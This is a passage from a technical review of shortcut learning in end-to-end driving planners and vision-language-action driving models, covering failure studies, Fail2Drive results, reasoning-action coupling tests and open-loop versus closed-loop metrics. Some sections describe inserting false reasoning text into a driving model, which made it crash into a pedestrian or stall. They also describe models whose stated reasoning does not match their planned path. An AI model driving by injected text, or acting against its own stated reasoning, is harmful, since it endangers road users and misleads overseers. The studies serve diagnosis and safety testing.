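According to Zimmerlin and colleagues, PDM-Lite gets around an obstacle by shifting a short stretch of its route into the next lane, so its lane changes look much alike. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved PlanT 2.0 closer to a construction site, the planner's path did not steepen enough and ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite also passes obstacles closely, so a planner that copies its path with even small errors can scrape them.

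The planner may have learned the only maneuver it was shown, which would explain these two failures without a spurious cue. Similarly, the recordings contain no crashes, which could explain why the planner tends to keep accelerating after one.

Another failure comes from information that only the expert had. On some rural roads, oncoming vehicles stray into the ego vehicle's lane, and the expert leaves them less room if there is a fence on its right. PlanT 2.0's input does not include fences, so it could not learn when to leave less room, and it repeatedly collided along the fence.

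### Staying in the wrong lane

A year earlier, Zimmerlin and colleagues had seen a camera-based planner depend on cones. They trained TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, on PDM-Lite's driving. At a construction site on a two-way road, the car waited for a gap and moved into the opposite lane. While the cones were in the camera image, the planned path led back to the correct lane. Once they left the image, the path continued in the wrong lane, where the car often hit oncoming traffic.

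The lidar still detected the cones at that point, so Zimmerlin and colleagues suspect that the planner relied too much on the camera. They inferred this from the planner's inputs and predicted paths during failed drives, without changing any input. A lack of memory could also be the cause, because a planner that treats each moment separately, as TransFuser does, has no record of leaving its lane to pass something. Erasing the cones from the image while the car was still beside them would show how much the path depends on seeing them.

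The same planner hit a pedestrian at night who was barely visible to the camera until the headlights reached them. The expert has access to pedestrians' positions and would have braked sooner. By the time the pedestrian became visible, the car was in a situation the expert had never been in, and the planner did not brake. Zimmerlin and colleagues attribute this failure to distribution shift. PlanT 2.0's acceleration close to the parked car has a similar cause.

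Their experiments also show that how developers weight the recordings can create a shortcut. TransFuser++ chooses its target speed from eight classes, and its original training gave common classes less weight. The most common class, a target speed of zero, had a weight of 0.29, while 16 meters per second had 4.76. Many frames in the zero-speed class show a car waiting at a red light, but the class also includes braking for pedestrians and stop signs. Because these frames had so little weight, a network could ignore short braking phases with little effect on its training loss. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 in a town withheld from training.

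Zimmerlin and colleagues then selected frames by whether the expert's target speed or path changed, an approach similar to the keyframe weighting of Wen and colleagues. They kept all frames with a noticeable change and a random 14 percent of the others, which halved the dataset. The score on CARLA's official leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 5.2 for the full dataset, but scores for identical planners can differ by more than a point there, so the filter did not clearly improve the driving.

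### From object lists to cameras

PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects, so misreading an image cannot explain its failures. This makes the causes easier to trace, but it does not establish whether camera-based planners have the same shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues expected most of their findings to apply to other planners in CARLA, because those planners share the expert and the scenes that caused the failures.

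Fail2Drive gave them a way to check. The table shows how much the four best learned planners' combined scores for driving and success changed between the familiar and altered routes. HiP-AD and SimLingo use only cameras, and SimLingo is built on a vision-language model.

| Kind of change | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant objects added | +4.1% | -5.9% | -2.2% | -13.7% |
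| Unfamiliar obstacles to steer around | -27.1% | -32.2% | -30.6% | -44.4% |
| Unfamiliar reasons to slow down or stop | -5.6% | -9.0% | -7.8% | -6.2% |
| New behavior required | -46.6% | -64.2% | -43.9% | -59.7% |

Other models only partly shared PlanT 2.0's overreaction to harmless objects. When a construction site stood off to the right, PlanT 2.0 swerved as if its lane were blocked, whereas SimLingo slowed and prepared to change lanes but usually drove on. Overall, irrelevant objects hardly affected HiP-AD and TransFuser++.

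All four planners failed to avoid unfamiliar obstacles. When objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles blocked the lane, their combined scores dropped to between 11 and 23. PlanT 2.0 was given the objects' exact positions, so perception errors cannot explain its failure. TransFuser++ may have failed at the detection stage. In one example, the network did not detect an obstacle that was clearly visible in the lidar data.

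Planners trained in similar scenes can also depend on different parts of them. TransFuser++ relied on the warning sign at a construction site, which PlanT 2.0 ignored. Removing the sign lowered TransFuser++'s score from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the site's lidar pattern. This inference is plausible, but it is based on comparing two very different networks. They could have tested it by removing the sign from the lidar data alone.

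The object-based planner PlanT 2.0 and the camera-based planner SimLingo share another shortcut, which concerns right of way. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles cross a junction when the ego vehicle has priority. Both planners collided noticeably more often when an ordinary car did so. PlanT 2.0's developers may have strengthened this cue by giving emergency vehicles a separate object class and changing the expert so that it no longer crossed ahead of them.

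Part of the drop in the table's last row may reflect a missing skill rather than a shortcut. That row includes roads that trucks or hay bales block completely, where the car has to stop and wait for a minute. The training data contains no such situations. None of the 17 kinds of change tests the heading cue or the early braking for a parked car, and it is still unknown whether camera-based planners have learned either.

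Scores on the altered routes have since risen. The best learned planner in *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++, scored 67.5, and *ROSE-Drive* (2026) lists 78.3 for a newer planner, BridgeDrive. BridgeDrive scored 93.3 on the familiar routes, so it lost 16 percent on the altered ones, about the same as TransFuser++. With the ROSE-Drive runtime system added, BridgeDrive scored 95.1 on the familiar routes and 91.4 on the altered ones, a loss of 4 percent.

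### Rendering errors that reveal the right action

A simulator built from real recordings can avoid CARLA's repeated layouts, but it can add cues of its own. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe such a simulator at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software. They wanted the policy to practice recovering from its own errors, which requires camera views from positions the recorded car was never in.

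One of their simulators creates these views by reprojection. It estimates the distance to each point in a recorded image, moves the camera to a new position and redraws the points from there. Errors in these estimates, gaps behind objects and incorrect lighting distort the new image. The distortions grow with the camera's distance from the recorded position. That distance also largely determines the right action, because a car that has drifted farther has to steer back more. A policy can therefore learn to steer from the distortions, which do not exist on a real road. CARLA's shifted views lack this cue because the simulator can place a second camera in the scene and render its view exactly.

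Goff and colleagues say the policy exploited this correlation, which they call cheating. They do not report how they discovered this or how much it affected the driving, so the case is less well documented than PlanT 2.0's shortcuts.

Their remedy restricts how much the policy can learn from each image. One network turns the image into features, a second uses the features from the last two seconds to drive, and random noise added to the features during training limits the information that gets through. For a single feature, the limit is

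$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

bits, where SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. At equal strength, a feature carries at most half a bit, so 1,400 such features would carry 700 bits, roughly the total that Goff and colleagues allow. Because the first network trains to predict things such as lane lines and the car ahead, it presumably spends those bits on the road and drops fine distortions.

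The policy trained in the reprojection simulator returned to a good lane position in all 24 test scenarios and completed all 20 lane changes. These tests took place in MetaDrive, a simulator with its own graphics and without the distortions, so the policy must have learned to steer by the road as well. It also steered real cars on more than 47,000 trips. A policy trained only on the recordings passed 5 of the 24 lane tests and completed 8 of the 20 lane changes, although its open-loop error was slightly lower. But Goff and colleagues did not compare policies with and without the noise, so it is unclear how much the limit itself contributed.

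They also trained a policy in a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's motion. The policy passed all 24 lane tests and 19 of the 20 lane changes. They expect this approach to overcome the limits of reprojection as data and computing power grow.

### Changing the expert and the scenes

To address PlanT 2.0's shortcuts, Gerstenecker and colleagues propose new kinds of obstacles, more varied timing, wider safety margins, an expert whose driving varies, and larger shifts and rotations of the ego vehicle. They leave most of this to future work. The proposals target the causes they identified. For example, if cones also stood beside the road in training, a network that swerved for every cone would no longer match the expert.

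LEAD is the best-tested change to an expert. It reacts only to what the network's sensors can detect, but it is still a program with fixed rules, and a network can learn patterns in its driving too. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tune it by hand for CARLA and do not know whether the approach would work with human demonstrations.

One study combined CARLA data with real recordings for NAVSIM, but used only the simulator's labels for objects and roads. It left out the expert's driving to avoid a mismatch with the human drivers' style. The planner's score rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM's first version and from 28.3 to 31.4 on the second. Simulated scenes can thus help train a network's perception without also teaching it how a programmed expert drives.

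DAgger is another option. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applies a version of it to SimLingo, focusing on routes SimLingo drives poorly, and improves SimLingo's results on Fail2Drive's altered routes.

Developers can also leave the network as it is and check its commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) added such a check to TFv6, the planner trained on LEAD's driving. Its rules use radar to find solid objects of any type on the planned path, and brake or limit the throttle if the car could not otherwise stop in time. On Fail2Drive, this raised the success rate by 15 percent and cut serious collisions by up to 53 percent. The check makes a missed obstacle less dangerous but does not reduce the network's dependence on familiar objects.

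### Training on lanes and predicted collisions

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, change what the planner learns to match. They argue that causal confusion comes partly from the expert's paths themselves, which vary with driving style and small control errors that nothing in the scene explains. Their planner resembles VAD. It detects lane center lines and predicts how other road users will move, and training uses these outputs in three ways:

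1. The planner chooses between the current lane and the lanes to its left and right. The correct answer is the lane where the expert's path ends.
2. Each point of the expert's path moves to the nearest point on that lane's center line, if one is close enough. Otherwise the original point remains.
3. If the planned path would overlap another road user's predicted position, a penalty pushes it away.

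The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \in T_c} \max\big(0,\ \beta - \lVert \hat{p}_t - \hat{q}_t \rVert\big)$$

where $T_c$ is the set of moments at which the two would overlap, $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position, $\hat{q}_t$ is the other road user's predicted position, and $\beta$ is the distance beyond which the penalty stops. Ordinary imitation gives a planner no direct reason to avoid a collision, only a reason to resemble a driver who did.

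On Bench2Drive, the planner had a driving score of 78.08 and succeeded on 48.64 percent of routes, while VAD-Base scored 42.35 and succeeded on 15 percent. Huang and colleagues also added the parts one at a time and measured success in merging and overtaking scenarios.

| Training | Open-loop path error (m) | Success, merging (%) | Success, overtaking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
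| With center lines | 0.78 | 24.4 | 26.3 |
| And lane choice | 0.75 | 23.8 | 44.4 |
| And collision penalty | 0.77 | 35.0 | 73.3 |
| The three new signals without imitation | 2.89 | 31.3 | 35.6 |

The collision penalty brought the largest gain but slightly increased the open-loop error. The planner trained without the imitation loss had more than three times the open-loop error of the planner trained only by imitation, but it succeeded about twice as often.

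These large improvements in driving don't show that the planner relies less on spurious cues. Huang and colleagues did not test the trained planner with altered inputs, and better guidance about lanes and collisions could alone raise the scores. Their account of noisy human driving also fits Bench2Drive poorly because, as Zimmerlin and colleagues point out, the earlier planners on this benchmark learned from Think2Drive, a program trained by reinforcement learning.

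Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on the planner's own perception. If the network fails to detect an unfamiliar obstacle, as TransFuser++ did in Fail2Drive, the planner cannot steer around it. Testing the trained planner on scenes with the cones removed, or with the ego vehicle turned toward oncoming traffic, would show whether it relies on the shortcuts found in PlanT 2.0.

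## Driving models that describe a hazard but do not brake for it

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path, for example that the car should stop because a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are language models that accept images and have been further trained to output driving paths. Developers hoped that writing the explanation would make a model base its plan on the causes it had named and rely less on shortcut cues such as the car's own speed.

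In tests published in 2025 and 2026, several of these models described a hazard, and often wrote that the car should stop, but then planned a path straight through it. The results are less consistent on how much the text influences the path.

### Reasoning on top of imitation

The chipmaker NVIDIA set out this hope in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes its reasoning, and then outputs a path of about six seconds. Training has three stages:

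1. The model learns to predict the paths of human drivers, using a dataset of 80,000 hours of driving.
2. It learns to reproduce both the driver's path and a written explanation of it, on 700,000 video segments.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards sound explanations, agreement between explanation and path, and good paths.

Stages 1 and 2 train the model by imitation, and stage 3 still rewards it for staying close to the driver's path. The reward for agreement between text and path does not guarantee that the text guides the path, because the model could also get this reward by learning to write explanations that fit the path it is about to output.

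NVIDIA tried to keep hindsight out of the explanations by having human labelers pick out the relevant objects from the two seconds before a decision, and only then look at what the driver did. Under the guidelines, labelers favored the immediate cause of a stop, so in a queue at a red light they named the stopped car ahead instead of the light. A model trained on such labels has few examples that link those stops to the light.

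On difficult scenes, models trained with explanations had a path error of 0.868 meters, compared with 0.994 meters for models trained without them. In closed-loop simulation, training with explanations reduced the rate of leaving the road by 35 percent. These results show that the training helped, but not that the path depends on the explanations the model generates while driving.

Most later tests used two released versions, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) notes that the released Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) still describes Alpamayo-1.5 as imitation-oriented.

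### DriveMind and the removal of inputs

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai et al., 2025) introduces DriveMind, a dataset built to test whether a driving model's reasoning affects its plan. It contains about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, each with camera images, the expert's path and a written explanation. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after seeing the expert's future path, so they justify a decision that was already known. Each sample also gives the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal as text.

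The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on versions of the dataset with different parts removed. The copies learned only by imitating the expert's path and, where included, the explanation. The researchers scored every model in open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the closed-loop tests, other road users followed their recorded paths. The table gives scores out of 100 at a three-second horizon.

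| Images | Reasoning | Ego and navigation data | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| Yes | No | All | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55 |
| No | No | All | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| Yes | Yes | No past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09 |
| Yes | Yes | Navigation only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |

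Removing both the images and the reasoning changed the scores by less than half a point. Removing the ego and navigation data lowered the open-loop score by 38 points and the closed-loop score by 13. As on nuScenes, part of the open-loop drop comes from the missing speed information. The model without these data still scored 79 in closed loop, so it could plan from images.

The blind model's closed-loop score is surprisingly high, given that the blind planner AD-MLP completed no Bench2Drive routes. Song and colleagues report closed-loop scores at horizons of one, two and three seconds. If the drives were that short, the blind model had little time to hit anything.

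Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether one model's path depends on what it wrote about the scene. This is true of the table, but Song and colleagues also changed the inputs of a single trained model. Its closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 92.27 when they replaced its images with those of a contradictory scene, and to 92.17 when they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one. They report only average scores for this test, which could hide changes in individual paths.

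Reinforcement learning on 1,000 further samples, with rewards for accurate positions and speeds and a correct output format, did not help. The model that had already learned from DriveMind scored slightly lower afterward, at 91.74. A copy trained without the imitation stage scored 84.51 with the ego and navigation data but only 55.44 without them.

They also measured attention in the model with both kinds of training. While it generated its reasoning, 11.5 percent of the attention in the final layer went to the images. While it generated the path, 1.8 percent went to the images, 27 percent to the ego and navigation data, and 19 percent to the reasoning. The reasoning received this much attention even though replacing the decision in it had almost no effect.

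Their perturbation probe is an input intervention, despite its name. It adds a false sideways velocity to the ego data and compares the shift in the planned endpoint with the shift that this velocity would produce:

$$\text{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert p_i-\tilde{p}_i\rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T}$$

Here $p_i$ and $\tilde{p}_i$ are the endpoints before and after the change, $v_i$ is the car's speed, $T$ is the length of the plan, and $\delta$ is the false velocity as a fraction of the speed. At 10 meters per second, a $\delta$ of 0.1 would carry the car 3 meters sideways in 3 seconds. A planner that followed the false velocity exactly would have an RID of 1.

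At a $\delta$ of 0.1, the model's RID was 2.17, and its endpoints moved by 5.89 meters on average. A model can follow a false velocity without using a shortcut, but this one moved its endpoint twice as far as that velocity implied, even though the images showed a car going straight. GPT-4o, a general model not trained for driving, had an RID of 1.35.

In a related test, the researchers swapped left and right in the car's past path. In every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning still supported the correct turn, but the path it produced turned the other way.

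### Three possible reasons for not braking

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied Alpamayo-1.5 without retraining it. They asked three questions about a car that approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane:

- Do the network's visual features contain the obstacle?
- Can the part of the network that generates paths produce a suitable stop?
- Does the obstacle change the plan enough?

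If the answers are yes, yes and no, they call the fault a perception-action binding gap. Better vision would not fix it.

One test of whether the visual features contain the obstacle used pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood 8 to 30 meters ahead. A simple probe of the features told the two apart with an AUC of 0.998, meaning that it would correctly rank a random scene with an obstacle against one without 99.8 percent of the time. Yet 58.1 percent of the sampled plans entered the patch of road the obstacle occupied, and at six other sites 65.0 percent did.

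Some of these contacts were unavoidable because a car or truck 8 meters ahead in the lane left too little room to stop. Most plans at that distance did brake almost to a standstill.

The probe's result also shows only that the features distinguish an obstacle from an empty road. The probe failed when Cercola and colleagues moved from CARLA to scenes reconstructed from real recordings. After they refitted it, it was still better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one. The features clearly encode the presence of an object in the lane, but there is less evidence that they encode whether the car should brake for it.

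### What the planned distance depends on

Cercola and colleagues measured how much each input influenced the plan by removing or replacing one at a time in 120 real clips. Removing the record of the car's own motion shifted the plan along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Replacing the reasoning with reasoning from another clip had the smallest effect. On 120 unusual clips, with roadworks or dense crowds of pedestrians, the car's motion still had about 12 times as much influence as the cameras. The cameras had more relative influence on steering than on the plan along the road.

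The factor of ten overstates how much the model relies on the shortcut. The record of past motion is the model's only information about its speed, and a good planner would also depend heavily on its speed in an ordinary clip with nothing to brake for.

A similar problem affects the test on 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. But most of the objects were cars parked at the curb, and none required braking, so there was no reason for the plan to depend on them.

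The CARLA pairs are better evidence because the obstacle there did require a response. In one test, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance increased by only 0.41 meters. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so Cercola and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence. Most plans at 8 meters were also already close to a stop, so they could not have become much shorter.

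### Collisions in closed loop

A plan that runs into an obstacle may not end in a collision, because the model replans many times as it approaches. Cercola and colleagues therefore had Alpamayo-1.5 drive in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes.

The first test placed a stationary vehicle 40 meters ahead in the car's lane. Over 24 pairs of drives, the rate of frontal collisions rose from about one in four without the vehicle to about four in five with it. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven without a collision, it crashed in 13 once the vehicle was added. Gentle braking of at most 1.4 meters per second squared would still have been enough to avoid a collision at the relevant moments.

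An inserted vehicle might look artificial, so the second test used a lead car already in the recording. The car either drove on as recorded or stopped at a point on its recorded path. In 24 scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It drove about 2 meters per second slower than when the lead car kept going, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. It never hit the lead car when that car drove on.

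These drives are the strongest evidence for the fault because they show what happens when a stop is necessary and possible. Ordinary recordings hardly ever contain such a moment, because human drivers brake well before it arises. In the 273 recorded scenes, only 2.5 percent of the plans entered an object's footprint.

### Correcting the plan as it forms

The remaining question is whether Alpamayo-1.5 can produce a suitable stop at all. It generates a path by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. Cercola and colleagues left the network unchanged but added a push to every step:

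$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v(x) - \eta\,\nabla E(x)$$

Here $x$ is the partly formed path, $v(x)$ is the network's own adjustment to it, and $h$ is the step size. The penalty $E$ grows as the path extends past a safe stopping point, which the method calculates from the obstacle's position and length. The method uses the gradient $\nabla E$ to correct the path so that the penalty falls, and $\eta$ sets the strength of this correction.

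When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and length, the share of plans that entered its footprint fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent. The remaining cases were all at a distance of 8 meters. In the drives with a stopping lead car, collisions fell from 13 to zero, but the correction was very cautious, leaving a median gap of 18 meters to the car ahead.

This shows that the path generator can produce a stop, but the researchers' formula pushed it toward stopping. The plans that braked almost to a standstill at 8 meters without any correction are more direct evidence that the model can brake.

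A real car would have to find the obstacle itself, so Cercola and colleagues tried to estimate the obstacle's position from the model's own visual features. The table gives the share of plans that entered the obstacle's footprint at the six additional CARLA sites.

| Source of the obstacle's position | Plans entering the footprint (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 65.0 |
| Features averaged over the image | 28.6 |
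| Features read with their locations | 11.7 |
| Exact position from the simulator | 6.0 |

The estimates worked well in CARLA but not in the reconstructed real scenes. In the drives with the stopping lead car, the researchers supplied the exact position and kept the correction on throughout. The correction is therefore mainly a diagnostic tool so far.

Two other models were tested for the same fault. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12 percent of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, although it often described the vehicle when there was one. VaVAM plans from video without a speed input, but this did not make it respond safely. Its planned paths entered obstacles less often, yet in closed loop it collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 and usually also left the road.

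### Pedestrians and cars added to real images

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures also occur in real camera images. They drew a pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded scenes, on the path the recorded car later drove, and changed nothing else in the images apart from adding a shadow. A standard object detector found the added objects in 99.3 percent of the front-camera images, so they were easy to recognize.

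The table gives the percentage of safe plans when the car would reach the object in two seconds. Braking could still prevent every collision. If the models had ignored the objects, at most 2.7 percent of these plans would have been safe.

| Model | Source of scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | NVIDIA | 37.8 | 38.0 | 27.4 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 36.2 | 18.1 | 27.2 |
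| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The Alpamayo models react to the objects, but usually not enough. When a pedestrian was added, their reasoning nearly always mentioned the person and switched to slowing or stopping. This matches the gap that Cercola and colleagues describe.

The failures with cars had a different cause. Alpamayo-1.5 described the added car as stationary in only 33 percent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24 percent. Alpamayo-1.5 most often generated text about keeping its distance, as if the car were moving. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the models learned to treat a car ahead as moving. If so, the error arises before the plan, and linking the text more closely to the path would not correct it.

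### Does the text change the path?

Two groups found that the reasoning text of Alpamayo-1.5 affects how it drives. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) replaced this text while the model drove along an empty street in CARLA. When the text described a stopped car that was not there, each plan became about 0.4 meters shorter over two seconds. These changes added up, and after 5.9 seconds the car had traveled 20 meters less than usual. On another empty route, the model generated text about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it never reached the end. When the text was replaced with an instruction to accelerate, the model completed the route every time.

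The text could also cause a crash. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a statement that the road was clear while a pedestrian stood near the curb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the model stopped despite the same statement.

Without inserted text, Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for the obstacle in all of these trials, which seems to contradict the collisions in AlpaSim. But the obstacles in CARLA stood 50 or 60 meters ahead on streets with no other traffic, so the model had more time to react and fewer distractions. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that CARLA's images are unlike the model's training data, which probably weakens its vision and exaggerates the influence of the text. No one has run both tests under the same conditions.

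Manalu and colleagues used real recordings and compared edits that changed the meaning of a model's reasoning with edits that only reworded it. Reversing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved the path by 0.64 meters more than rewording it did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 meters, about five times as much. The text therefore had some influence on the path, but much less than the images.

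Theodoridis and colleagues found the same order of importance. Instructing Alpamayo-1.5 to stop immediately lowered its collision rate by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still collided. The instruction made little difference to Alpamayo 2. Hiding the text from the path generator moved the endpoint of the four-second path by 2.18 meters for Alpamayo-1.5 and 1.36 meters for Alpamayo 2.

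These results show that the reasoning in Alpamayo-1.5 has some causal effect on its driving. They are compatible with the smaller effects that Cercola and colleagues measured, because the reasoning can affect the driving and still be too weak to make the car stop.

Text affects how other models drive, but for reasons unrelated to its meaning. ORION learned from driving in CARLA, and in the Uber tests its stated intention usually matched its driving. But Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text that made ORION slow down, and shuffling the words did not weaken the effect. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it. Manalu and colleagues likewise found that removing the text altogether affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its content.

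Agreement between a model's text and its path is poor evidence that one causes the other, since both can follow from the same images. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports that when degraded images changed Alpamayo-R1's explanation, the path deviated 5.3 times as much as when the explanation stayed the same, but the degraded images could have caused both changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, and instead checks every step from observation to action.

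A mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its path can also mislead. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side named in its reasoning in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. However, the examples that Manalu and colleagues show are small movements within or near the lane, and on a bend the curve of the road could easily shift the path's endpoint more than these movements do.

### Teaching a model to brake

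ReCogDrive, which plans without writing out any reasoning, may help show where the weak reactions come from. Its developers released a version from each training stage, and Theodoridis and colleagues tested each one at speeds below 20 kilometers per hour. The table shows how many percentage points safer the plans became when a stationary car was visible.

| Training so far | NAVSIM score | Gain in safe plans |
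|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on driving tasks | 84.1 | 10.4 |
| And imitation of human paths | 86.5 | 4.9 |
| And reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM score | 90.8 | 3.3 |

The benchmark score rose at each stage while the model's reaction to the hazard weakened. The imitation stage also introduced a new path generator, so imitation may not explain all of the weakening at that stage.

Theodoridis and colleagues then retrained the path generator of the imitation-trained version, leaving the vision and language parts unchanged. They trained it on 11,742 scenes with an object in the way, using target paths that braked in time where possible. They also included an equal number of scenes with the same objects beside the path, so that the model could not learn to brake at any sign of image editing.

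After 276 training steps, the average gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which were not in the new training scenes. The researchers also tested unedited images with a stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the reported speed. The share of safe plans in this test rose from 6.8 to 54.2 percent.

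Because the vision and language parts did not change, they must already have contained enough information to show that the path was blocked. This supports a gap between perception and action, but it also suggests a simpler cause than a shortcut. Careful human drivers rarely brake hard, so a model that imitates them has few examples to learn from. When Theodoridis and colleagues sampled 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, reinforcement learning would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3 percent of the scenes, because the model almost never produced a stop that training could reward.

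Their tests are all open-loop, so they do not show whether the retrained model would stop in time when it drives, or whether it would brake too often in ordinary traffic.

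## What each kind of test can and cannot reveal

Developers rely on open-loop tests, such as those run on the retrained ReCogDrive, because they are cheap, safe and repeatable. Several groups have measured how well these tests predict driving performance by scoring many networks in both open and closed loop.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks on between 12 minutes and 80 hours of CARLA driving. They measured each network's steering error on recordings at several stages of training and had it drive 25 routes. In a new town with new weather, mean squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of routes completed.

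Average error on recordings can hide the mistakes that cause crashes. Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in all of them, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Adding side cameras to the test recordings raised the correlation to 0.77, because their images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off the expert's path.

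The correlation of 0.39 probably understates the relation somewhat, because Codevilla and colleagues calculated it after discarding the half of the networks with the largest errors, and narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation. A bigger limitation for studying shortcuts is that the networks only steered, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. No network could stall at a green light or copy its own braking, so the experiment cannot show whether prediction error reveals those faults.

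*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of TransFuser on longer and harder routes. The two error measures that had worked best with a single camera in 2018 did worse. One counts how often the network confuses left, right and straight ahead, and the other counts errors larger than a tenth of the expert's steering angle.

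One measure gives more weight to frames where the network is uncertain. Uncertainty is estimated by running each frame through the network several times with random parts switched off, then taking the variance of the outputs. Weighting frames this way improved predictions of driving performance, but it may not help much with shortcuts, because a network that copies its previous action could be quite certain, and wrong, when a light turns green.

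*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares different planners' published Bench2Drive results with their displacement errors and NAVSIM scores. The table shows the absolute value of each correlation, since a good planner has a low error but a high score.

| Study | Networks | Open-loop measure | Closed-loop measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
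| Codevilla and colleagues, 2018 | Better half of 45 | Squared steering error | Success rate | 0.39 |
| The same | The same | Left, right or straight | Success rate | 0.65 |
| The same | The same | Error above a tenth of the angle | Success rate | 0.64 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Left, right or straight | Driving score | 0.22 |
| The same | 82 | Error above a tenth of the angle | Driving score | 0.56 |
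| The same | 82 | Uncertainty-weighted error | Driving score | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Displacement error | Driving score | 0.36 (ranks) |
| The same | 8 | NAVSIM score | Driving score | 0.90 (ranks) |

The rank correlation of 0.36 for displacement error doesn't match the values Wang and colleagues list, which give about 0.14. With seven planners, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. UniAD had the smallest displacement error of the seven but the second-worst driving score.

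The NAVSIM score did much better, although eight planners are a small sample. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Its lower rank on Bench2Drive remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues attribute it to cautious driving, which they say Bench2Drive penalizes as too slow, but by their own account the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two planners that beat it on Bench2Drive.

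Even a correlation of 0.90 across ordinary planners does not mean that a test would catch a particular shortcut. All eight planners use current sensor data, and the correlation mostly reflects their general skill. For instance, Löwens and colleagues' planner without current camera images lost far less of its score on NAVSIM's first version than on Bench2Drive.

### Why the gap grows with time

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how planners trained for NAVSIM drive in a new simulator without further training. Their open-loop scores predicted their driving reasonably well for the first four seconds, which is as far ahead as they plan. The correlation fell quickly as the drives grew to 8, 12 and 16 seconds. It is based on only about five planners, but the decline is consistent with the bound on compounding errors.

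This result need not conflict with the 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found, because the two comparisons measure different things. Developers normally train a planner separately for NAVSIM and for Bench2Drive, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a design that does well on one also does well on the other. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a particular trained network that scores well can also drive.

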